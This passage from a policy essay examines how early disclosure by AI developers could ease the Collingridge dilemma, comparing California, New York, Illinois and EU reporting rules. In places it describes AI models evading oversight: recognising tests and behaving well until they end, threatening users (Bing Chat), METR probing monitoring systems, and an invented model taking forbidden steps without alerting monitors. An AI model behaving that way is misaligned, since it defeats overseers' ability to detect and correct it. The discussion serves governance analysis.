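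Irreversible harm is a more demanding test, and Thierer makes an exception for it. In the same post, he says an outright ban is justified when someone can show that a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. Very few risks would meet all five conditions in time. In 1974, the danger from CFCs was potentially catastrophic and would take decades to reverse, but it was not immediate, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The American ban on CFC aerosols would therefore not have met Thierer's conditions. Neither would a ban on leaded gasoline in 1925, because Henderson warned that the poisoning would be gradual.

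Slow harms are especially hard to remedy afterwards. Suppose each year's use of a product causes one unit of damage, which appears ten years later. If a government bans the product on the day the first damage appears, ten units are already unavoidable. The requirement that a risk be immediate therefore rules out early bans in many of the cases where a later ban works worst.

Thierer does accept some weaker forms of precaution. He finds permit systems for aircraft and medicines easier to justify than bans, and he expects genetic editing to need some control in advance. But he thinks banning all new AI technologies over a possible "Terminator scenario" would be imprudent. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he instead favors continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers, professional bodies and others to head off risks as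 they develop.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share some of his doubts about early rules. They mention a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made largely obsolete. However, they think leaving AI to the market makes sense only to people who doubt that it will become extremely powerful, since hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons and deal with the consequences later. A government also needs years to hire experts and set up secure testing, so if it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but start collecting information and building the capacity to regulate.

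This is a good answer to Thierer because it accepts his concern about the burden of restrictions. Winter and Bullock say that a US reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They understate the work, since someone has to run the tests and write the email, but the rule would still have been far less of a burden than delaying a model.

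Permissionless innovation also depends on disclosure, a dependence Thierer does not emphasise. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, and only its developer can see the evidence, they will lose even when they are right. A default in favour of innovation is fair only if critics can see that evidence too. Disclosure should appeal to Thierer, who wants better risk modelling and more communication about risk, although he may prefer it to be voluntary. Disclosure would not be enough to prevent irreversible harm, because a government that learned of the danger would still need the power to stop the release.

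### Who counts as affected

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation use the dilemma mostly to explain why people should think about a technology early. They say these writers pay less attention to Collingridge's ideas about competition, expert dogmatism and scale, and tend to neglect accountability, meaning who must answer to whom for the direction a technology takes. This criticism of Collingridge's readers doesn't weaken his argument, but it helps explain why people so often treat the dilemma as a shortage of information, even though half of it concerns power.

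Genus and Stirling make a more serious criticism of Collingridge himself. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he never explained how to decide in advance who they are, how they should take part, or how they could influence decisions when others had much more power. He studied cases in which these people were left out, but did not show how to include them. Genus and Stirling add that later writers, including those on responsible innovation, still struggle with these problems.

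The knowledge problem makes it even harder to invite everyone a technology will affect, because organisers would have to know its effects in advance. In 1908, nobody could have asked parents to speak for children who would breathe in lead from gasoline, because leaded gasoline did not exist yet. With AI, it is easy to think of inviting programmers and illustrators, but much harder to identify the people whom a future model will harm in a way no one has considered.

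Organisers can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing participants without considering who will be affected, for instance by drawing names at random from the whole population. But a random panel can easily miss a small group. If a technology will seriously harm 1% of the population, a panel of 12 has about an 11% chance of including anyone who will be harmed (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11), and a panel of 100 has about a 63% chance. Elected representatives in principle speak for everyone, but they may also overlook a group that is small, scattered or unaware that it is at risk. Combining several methods would probably work better than using any one alone, and people who later discover that a technology affects them should be able to join.

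Genus and Stirling conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is through democracy, with open disagreement among experts and interest groups. Collingridge likewise saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a particular policy, as long as others could challenge them. But he worried that some interests could pay for far more expertise than others.

This changes the question from whether society can control a technology to who in society can control it. A government might regulate AI early and skilfully, but only to benefit the companies that build it. That would not count as social control by Collingridge's own standard, because the people usually left out would still have no influence.

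The same could happen with disclosure. If a developer sends its evidence of risk only to a security agency, the government may learn more while everyone else learns nothing. If it publishes a 300-page technical report instead, a union or a patients' group may have nobody who can judge whether the tests were any good. Those groups would need independent experts, money to pay them, and officials who have to answer their questions.

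## How early disclosure could change the timing

When a new AI model appears, it may have dangers that only its developer knows about, and outsiders can learn about these from early disclosure. Other dangers may be unknown to everyone, some effects will depend on how people use the model, and people disagree about what some of the public evidence means. Disclosure does not directly resolve these uncertainties, but it can help outsiders investigate them.

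### What developers know and what nobody knows

Bengio and colleagues distinguish gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries. A scientific gap is a question that even the developer cannot answer. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, explain why it gave a particular answer or be sure that their tests have found everything dangerous it can do. An information asymmetry exists when the developer has evidence that policymakers lack, such as what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Policymakers would still lack this evidence even if scientists closed every gap in understanding.

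Outsiders cannot easily produce their own information about leading AI models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so a university can't build its own copy to check a company's results. Leading companies also use internal models more capable than those they offer to the public.

Some harms appear only when a model is in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the others on standard tests. A developer could have published those scores without revealing the problem.

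Other evidence is already public but disputed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. People who read that statement could still disagree about how likely an attack was, or whether the danger justified a new law.

Disclosure can help with these other kinds of ignorance by giving outsiders systems and test results to examine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He needed access to the systems to do this, and a written report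 would probably not have been enough. A hospital that knows where a model failed in tests has a better idea of what to watch for on the wards, and people who disagree about a danger can at least argue from the same measurements.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists information asymmetry and the Collingridge dilemma as separate reasons why governance falls behind technology. But the two overlap when a developer withholds information about a technology during the period when it would have been easy to change.

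### From evidence to action

For disclosure to change anything, a developer has to look for a danger, find it and report it. Someone outside the company then has to understand the report, and someone with authority has to act on it.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works against ordinary company secrecy but loses usefulness as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, the developer may find nothing wrong and honestly report that the model is safe. Rost presents this loss of usefulness as a hypothesis, because a comparison of six existing arrangements could not separate the effect of more capable AI from that of immature institutions.

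A developer that finds the cause of a problem may keep it private. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the problems without publishing a report. The public had seen the behaviour, but other developers could not learn which technical choices had led to it.

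A published report may also do little for the people it is supposed to help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that laws requiring developers to describe their training data often require information that doesn't serve the laws' stated purpose. For example, California requires developers to say whether their data includes personal information, but a person can't learn from a general answer whether it includes theirs. Outsiders would also struggle to catch a false report, because they can't find out by questioning a model whether people agreed to the use of their data.

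Finally, people with authority may understand a warning and do too little. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of internet security. The danger was public by 1976, when an article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes and argued that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. Twelve years later, a graduate student released a program that spread to 5 to 10% of computers on the internet within a day. The courts convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained as the internet grew into a commercial network, and by then they were very hard to remove.

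Some invented figures show how these steps combine. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | No duty to report | Duty to report | Duty to report and more authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer looks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It finds the danger | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| It reports the danger | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| A recipient understands | 70% | 70% | 70% |
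| Someone acts | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| All five steps succeed | 4% | 18% | 32% |

The duty to report changes only one step, but it makes action four and a half times as likely. The process still fails more than 80% of the time, however. Even if the developer reported every danger it found, the chance of success would rise only to about 20%. Beyond that point, better testing or more authority to act would achieve more than stricter reporting.

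### A timing example

Even if every step succeeds, action may come too late. In another invented example, changing a model becomes very expensive at month 12 because thousands of businesses depend on it by then. The developer finds evidence of a danger at month 2. An agency that already has the necessary powers needs 3 months to act on the evidence, and a legislature needs 18.

| Case | Outsiders learn | Agency acts | Legislature acts |
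|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the evidence at month 2 and keeps it secret for a year | Month 14 | Month 17 | Month 32 |
| Developer finds it at month 2 and discloses it a month later | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 21 |
| Developer finds it at month 13 and discloses it at once | Month 13 | Month 16 | Month 31 |

If the developer keeps the evidence secret for a year, even the agency acts too late. If it discloses the evidence at month 3, the agency has six months to spare, but the legislature is still nine months late. If nobody finds the evidence until month 13, no disclosure rule can help, because the change was already very costly by then.

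Action comes in time if

F + D + R < 12

where F is the month in which the developer finds the evidence, D is the delay before outsiders learn of it, and R is the time they need to respond. The agency can therefore tolerate a delay of almost seven months when F is 2. This leaves room for the developer to check its results before it raises an alarm. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. Under the 90-day limit alone, evidence found just after one report would wait about three months for the next. Outsiders would learn at month 5 and the agency would act at month 8, still in time.

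For the legislature, R alone is more than 12, so it would be late even if the developer found and disclosed the danger on the first day. Eighteen months is also fairly quick for a legislature. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government took nearly a decade to require belts in new cars. A legislature that wants to control a technology that moves this fast has to give someone else the authority beforehand or find a way to delay the costly stage beyond month 12. For example, if the agency stopped the developer from taking on new business customers at month 6, and this delayed the costly stage until month 24, the legislature's decision at month 21 would come in time.

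The example exaggerates the importance of a single date. Change usually gets harder gradually, so a late warning can still be useful. If the cost of change grew by 10% a month, a law at month 21 would cost about a third as much to carry out as the same law at month 32 (1 / 1.1¹¹ ≈ 0.35). Early disclosure would therefore help the legislature too, though the change would still be expensive.

### Three versions of the claim

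The strong version of the case for disclosure is that it is the main way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because if developers shared their evidence early enough, existing institutions could do most of what else is needed. Casper and colleagues come closest to this position but don't fully hold it. They argue that if governments want AI policy to rest on evidence, their first regulatory goal must be to produce that evidence.

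Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban is substantive, while a requirement to register a model with the government is process regulation. They accept that ignorance may be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these impose little burden and reduce the ignorance. This is a persuasive reply to people who want to wait for evidence before passing any law.

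However, a first step need not be the most important one. Several of the fifteen goals that Casper and colleagues list go beyond disclosure, such as having government institutes do their own research and independent experts assess each advanced model. These measures would uncover dangers that developers had missed, which a duty to disclose existing evidence could not do.

Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position, that disclosure is necessary but often insufficient. One reason they give is that developers can share only what they know, and they do not fully understand the technology. They therefore also recommend independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar position on copyright. It proposes letting outsiders inspect records of training data while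 developers can still modify or retrain their models, and concludes that its proposals would narrow the Collingridge dilemma "without resolving it". An author who learned that a company had used her books would still have far less bargaining power than the company.

The weak version of the argument for early disclosure is that it makes stronger measures possible, even though it does little on its own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper about the standard tests that developers use to measure AI, calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but "a necessary precondition for stronger ones". For example, if companies had to say when they last updated a test and whether its questions had leaked into the training data, they could still use a bad test, but critics could challenge a misleading score.

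In both the middle and weak versions, something must follow disclosure. The versions differ in how much disclosure achieves by itself, which probably depends on who receives the evidence. In the timing example, disclosure at month 3 makes a great difference because an agency is ready to use the evidence. If only a legislature could act, the same disclosure would merely reduce the delay.

### Telling regulators and telling the public

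A developer can give its evidence to a regulator, to the public or to both. Charnock and colleagues recommend a short public report on a company's internal models and a fuller confidential one for regulators and trusted evaluators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on predicting AI risks also favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping details for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted recipients' security clearance and legal duties to determine which dangers they were shown.

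Only public disclosure directly informs voters. Suppose the agency in the timing example acts at month 6 on confidential evidence. It may control the technology well, but voters cannot judge whether it was too harsh or too lenient. If it does nothing, they may never learn that it had a decision to make. The agency could reduce this problem by announcing that it had received a serious warning, describing its response, and publishing the evidence later. Voters would still have to trust its account of the evidence during the period when the evidence mattered most.

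Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice a technology's harms. Public evidence also reaches people who can act without a new law. A bank can decline to buy a model, and engineers can refuse to work on it.

But publishing evidence does not mean that many people will read it. Shen and colleagues cite research which found that most people consider the flood of information from disclosure laws neither comprehensible nor useful. Most voters will therefore learn about AI risks from journalists and campaigners who have read the reports for them. It would help if the reports answered simple questions. Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

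- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- How much of the work on its training systems does a human expert review?

Some companies may fear that informed voters will demand tougher laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is hardly objectionable in a democracy.

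### A duty to report may discourage looking

A company that must publish whatever it learns about its products' risks may decide not to investigate them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies this in a model where companies can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and withholds bad news. Its silence makes customers somewhat suspicious, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never investigated.

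Suppose a company earns 3 if it says nothing, 5 if it reports that its product is safe and 1.5 if it reports that the product is harmful. Either result is equally likely. If disclosure is voluntary, the company earns 5 after good news and 3 after bad news, for an average of 4. Looking is therefore worth 1 to the company, compared with earning 3 for certain. If disclosure is compulsory, the average is only 3.25, so looking is worth 0.25. A study that costs 0.5 would go ahead under the voluntary rule but not under the compulsory one. (In the full model, customers' suspicion also lowers the earnings of silent companies, but looking is still worth more when disclosure is voluntary.)

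Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. But their case for voluntary disclosure doesn't apply well to dangerous AI. In their model, its advantage is that companies test for risks more often and so publish more good news, which lets people buy safe products with confidence. The extra bad news stays secret, and with AI the bad news is what outsiders most need to act early. However, a company might quietly fix the problems it finds, and the model leaves out this benefit of private knowledge.

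One remedy is to require companies to look for dangers as well as report them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly regulate how companies look for dangers, but they doubt that regulators know enough. For example, US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A government could require AI developers to test for familiar dangers, but a developer could pass every test without looking for new ones. Independent testers would help because they have less reason to avoid bad news.

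Without a duty to disclose, companies also have reasons to avoid putting evidence of dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. They argue that a duty to document risks, backed by outside scrutiny, would counter this incentive. Participants in the risk workshop suggested legal protection for developers that report a danger before they have a remedy. Such protection should cover the reporting but not the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by reporting it.

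The strength of the objection depends on how far companies cut back. In the earlier table, the duty raised the chance of a report from 20% to 90%. The chance that the developer looked would have to fall from 80% to below 18% before the duty did more harm than good. A fall that large seems unlikely for developers that already need to test their models to sell them, but could easily happen with an expensive study of a rare danger.

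### Reports may be selective

Developers choose what to test and how to describe the results, so a report can be accurate and still mislead. A company might publish ten reassuring tests and leave out an alarming one. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't check a report on internal models, but they think developers have little incentive to deceive, because a written report could embarrass them later. This is too hopeful, since decades passed before researchers compared ExxonMobil's public doubts about climate forecasts with its own scientists' predictions.

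Written reports do make deception easier to catch, though. In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues (2026) studied 53 countries that had introduced rules on disclosing companies' environmental, social and governance records. After the rules took effect, outside monitors detected significantly more misleading statements by companies. Wagner and colleagues suggest disclosure may work mainly by making misconduct easier to detect. Companies may also have made more misleading statements because they had to make more statements overall. The increase was concentrated among large, visible companies and in places with stronger scrutiny, which suggests AI reports will be more reliable if someone has the skill and money to check them.

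Direct access to models is a stronger check. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

### Details may help criminals

A report that explains exactly how a model helps someone build a weapon could serve as instructions. Computer security researchers have long faced a similar problem. They can tell a program's maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish the details. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that a government body can act as an intermediary, and recommends developing something similar for AI. It adds that security researchers won these arrangements only after years of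 legal threats, and that the terms of many AI products still forbid the work needed to find flaws.

Disclosure works less well when nobody knows how to repair the flaw. A software company can often fix a program within weeks, but an AI developer may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making the model less useful. The developer can still tell the public that the danger exists, how serious it is and what the company has done about it, while sharing the technical details with only a few experts. Voters do not need to see instructions for making a virus to decide whether companies should release models that can provide them.

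### Warnings may speed up competitors

A rival can learn something useful from a safety warning even if it contains no technical details. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to warn the people who could defend against it. More advanced projects are more likely to uncover dangers, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose the most when this happens, so they keep quiet more often.

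In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects uncover a danger. A public warning lets defenders prepare, which cuts the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the risk rises by 4 points if the rival speeds up. The table compares public warnings with a choice between public and confidential ones. The percentages of laboratories include only those that have found a danger.

| Arrangement | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in overall accident risk, in percentage points |
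|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings only, with a larger reward for reporting | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Public or confidential warnings, with the original reward | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.16 |

In this model, a larger reward for public warnings produces more of them but increases the risk of an accident, because the rival then speeds up after every warning. A confidential channel produces more reports and much less racing. Without an outside reward, voluntary public warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that shares the loss from an accident will not issue a warning that makes one more likely.

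Ding's figures also imply that a duty to publish every such finding would raise the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points. In the 20% of cases where there was a danger, the rival would speed up after each warning and add 4 points of risk, while the defenders removed 3. If every laboratory reported confidentially instead, and the defenders could do just as much with the information, the risk would fall by 0.6 points. But Ding chose these figures to illustrate the model and did not measure them. If the defenders removed 5 points after a public warning instead of 3, the duty to publish would lower the overall risk by 0.2 points.

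Bad news can also slow competitors down. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of problems with medical devices. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because companies reacted to information about their competitors' products. The effect may depend on what the bad news implies. A report that a heart valve fails makes similar valves look like a poor investment, whereas a report that an AI model can break into computers may make the model look more powerful. News that a model often ignores its instructions might instead make similar models look like a poor investment.

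Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that competitors may speed up if they learn that a company has shifted much of its computing power to internal research. They suggest publishing only general figures, or giving the details to regulators alone. As in Ding's model, this withholds information from voters as well as competitors. The developer could instead tell the regulator at once and the public a little later. In the timing example, the regulator would learn at month 3 and the public at month 6, which would give defenders three months to prepare and leave voters six months before change became very difficult. Competitors could still react once the information was public, but by then the regulator could already have acted.

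## What developers must disclose about AI risk, to whom and when

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to publish a general account of how they manage risk and to send officials further details in confidence.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes its approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation, which is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. New York's governor signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, 2026) in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, although some of its duties start a year later.

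These state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

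The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show the EU's AI Office that it complies.

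| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What triggers a report | Release, a critical safety incident, or the end of a reporting period for internal use | Same as California | Same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Crossing the threshold, a new or updated risk framework, release, or a serious incident |
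| Deadline | Release report by release day; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal use every 3 months | Same, but 72 hours for most incidents | Same as New York; audit report online within 30 days of receipt | Threshold notice in 2 weeks; framework 5 business days after confirmation; Model Report before release; incidents in 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | AI Office |
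| What the public sees | Risk framework, release report, anonymised yearly incident figures | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to manage risk |
| Permitted redactions in public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
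| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the European maximum would be $600 million. The revenue threshold also means that a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not have to send summaries about its internal models, however capable they were. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the laws' main penalties apply only to developers above the threshold.

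### Reports before and after harm

Most of the incident rules require developers to report harm that has already happened. The three states define a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, would count only if it led to death or injury. European officials would probably hear about such a theft sooner. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code's signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

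The remaining kind of incident involves no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state laws exclude deception during a test designed to bring it out. This avoids discouraging developers from testing, but such tests are also among the most likely ways to discover the danger early. Neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline applies to deception found this way.

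Release reports come earlier. In the three states, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish this on the day of release, before customers depend on the model but too late for anyone to object before it is released. In Europe, signatories send the AI Office a more detailed Model Report before release. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the risks.

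The internal-use summary is the most regular source of evidence about a model that nobody outside the company uses. Every three months, a large developer must send the state agency "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The laws do not require the underlying test data or set a standard for an adequate assessment. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule, which requires the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois but only written notice in California.

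Very few people will read these summaries, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and restrict access within the agency. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to send incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but do not expressly allow them to send internal-use summaries, so elected representatives there may know no more about unreleased models than voters do.

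The European Code goes further in one respect by requiring each signatory to estimate in its risk framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The company must explain its assumptions and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. The estimate may be wrong, but it could give officials months to prepare for a danger that no test has yet found.

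### A dangerous test result inside a company

Suppose a large developer trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets its engineers in California, New York and Illinois use it to write software. The company sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code. On 1 March 2027, its safety staff ask the new model to take forbidden steps without alerting the monitoring software, and it succeeds nearly every time. Nobody is harmed, and the engineers keep using the model under closer supervision.

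None of the three states would treat this as a critical safety incident, because the testers set out to produce the deception, so the agencies would have to wait for the internal-use summary. If the company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter and finishes assessing the result in March, the agencies would learn of it on 31 March, 30 days after the test. If the assessment takes until mid-April, they might not learn of it until 30 June, 121 days after the test. Either date would be early enough for the agency in the earlier timing example, which could wait almost seven months. But that agency had the power to make the company change its model, and these laws don't give the state agencies that power.

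They might also learn very little from the summary. Without seeing the results, they would find it hard to challenge a sentence such as "testing identified weaknesses in monitoring, which we have addressed". The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, but not those a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

If the test had shown instead that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company might have concluded that its own engineers were unlikely to misuse it and that the risk from internal use was therefore small. It might then have left the finding out of the summary. A duty to report risks from internal use is narrower than a duty to report the dangerous capabilities of internal models.

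The public would probably have to wait until the model's release. If the company released it on 1 December 2027, nine months after the test, the release report would have to summarise the risk assessments and their results. If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish that report. If it released a smaller model that the first one had helped to build, the report would cover the smaller model.

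Some clues might appear earlier. If the finding led the company to make a material change to its published risk framework, it would have to post the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's office must also report to the governor and legislative leaders every year from January 2028, and may include anything it considers relevant to frontier safety. California's yearly report covers only incidents its officials have reviewed.

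In Europe, it is uncertain whether the AI Act would apply to models that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the maker's own use. They conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies rely on internally. But the same passage excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that writes code for its successor.

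If the Act applies, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold. The AI Office would then know that a large model existed, but not what the March test had found. If the test led the company to update its risk framework, the AI Office would see the new version within five business days of its confirmation. But the framework describes procedures only at a high level, so officials could read that the company had tightened its monitoring without learning how easily the model had evaded the old system. The detailed results would go into the Model Report, which is due only before release, and any public summary would probably come later.

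If the model had instead evaded the monitoring on its own initiative during ordinary work, and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. A regulator could therefore learn of the same behaviour in three days or four months, depending on whether a tester had asked for it.

### Finding out which models exist

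The developer in this example follows the rules, but one that stayed silent would be much harder to deal with. Kwon and Casper explain that a regulator normally decides whether an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the law. To establish jurisdiction over an internal model, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator may have no right to demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

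A proposed federal law would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which developers to ask, and they might never notice a company that used its model only internally.

The problem is less severe for well-known companies. California officials can suspect, without seeing a secret document, that a company selling one of the world's leading chatbots has trained a frontier model. New York's law also requires large developers to register every two years. Illinois, which passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, requires registration every year. But the registers list developers and their owners, not their models, so an official could know which company to contact without knowing that it had a new model.

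Developers can also train a model quickly. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A company could therefore train a frontier model and start using it between two quarterly summaries, without any visible change to its buildings.

Kwon and Casper found two related gaps. The California and New York laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company but do not define the word, so it is unclear when an experiment becomes something the company relies on. Internal models also change continuously, and the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to report. Suppose a company reports only changes that improve a model's performance by at least 10%, and its engineers make 20 changes that each improve it by 2%. The company would report none of them, though together they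 improve performance by about 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49).

Regulators can learn something despite the jurisdiction problem, because a developer must send its quarterly summaries without waiting for a request. This works for companies that obey the rules, so the main difficulty is catching those that don't. Tax offices reduce a similar difficulty by collecting records from employers and banks. An AI regulator could ask data-center operators about very large training runs, although this would not help much when a developer owns the data centers it uses.

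### What internal reports could contain

Kwon and Casper suggest making the summaries more informative by adding the underlying test data and methods, and requiring further action when a model reaches certain capabilities. They also suggest basing the duties on what a model does, such as working with reduced safeguards or reaching sensitive systems, regardless of how the company labels its use. Officials would struggle to check a model's activity from outside the company. A limit on the total computing a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that thousands of people use and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

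Charnock and colleagues focus on what questions a report should answer. They would have reports cover any model that does privileged work, such as generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use it. This makes sense because releasing a model doesn't reduce its influence over its successor.

Besides the four priority questions, they would ask how long models work without human direction, what share of the company's internal computing the models use, who has access to them and which uses the company forbids. They would also ask whether the company has tried to make its models fool their monitors. In the invented case, an honest answer would reveal the result of the March test.

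Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports on all internal use over a section in the document accompanying each release, because much internal work isn't tied to a particular release. They also discuss a proposal for companies to report whenever something undermines their published argument that a model is safe. If the company had argued that its software would catch any forbidden step, the March test would have triggered a report at once. With such reports in place, a routine quarterly report could be short when little had changed.

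They admit that these reports would have costs:

- Some tests of a model's ability to do AI research need a lot of computing and are hard to run reliably.
- Details of internal use could reveal a company's research plans, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them.
- A company might examine its own practices less closely to avoid having to report what it found.
- Frequent reports might be rushed or inaccurate.

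Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much money or staff time reporting would take, but they expect most of it to be needed at the start, when a company lists its internal models. That initial effort is a weak reason to avoid reporting, since a company that cannot list the models working on its core systems probably cannot supervise them either. The risk of rushed reports is more serious. A developer that changes its models every day would need a clear rule about which changes to report, which Charnock and colleagues leave for later work.

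### Whistleblowers

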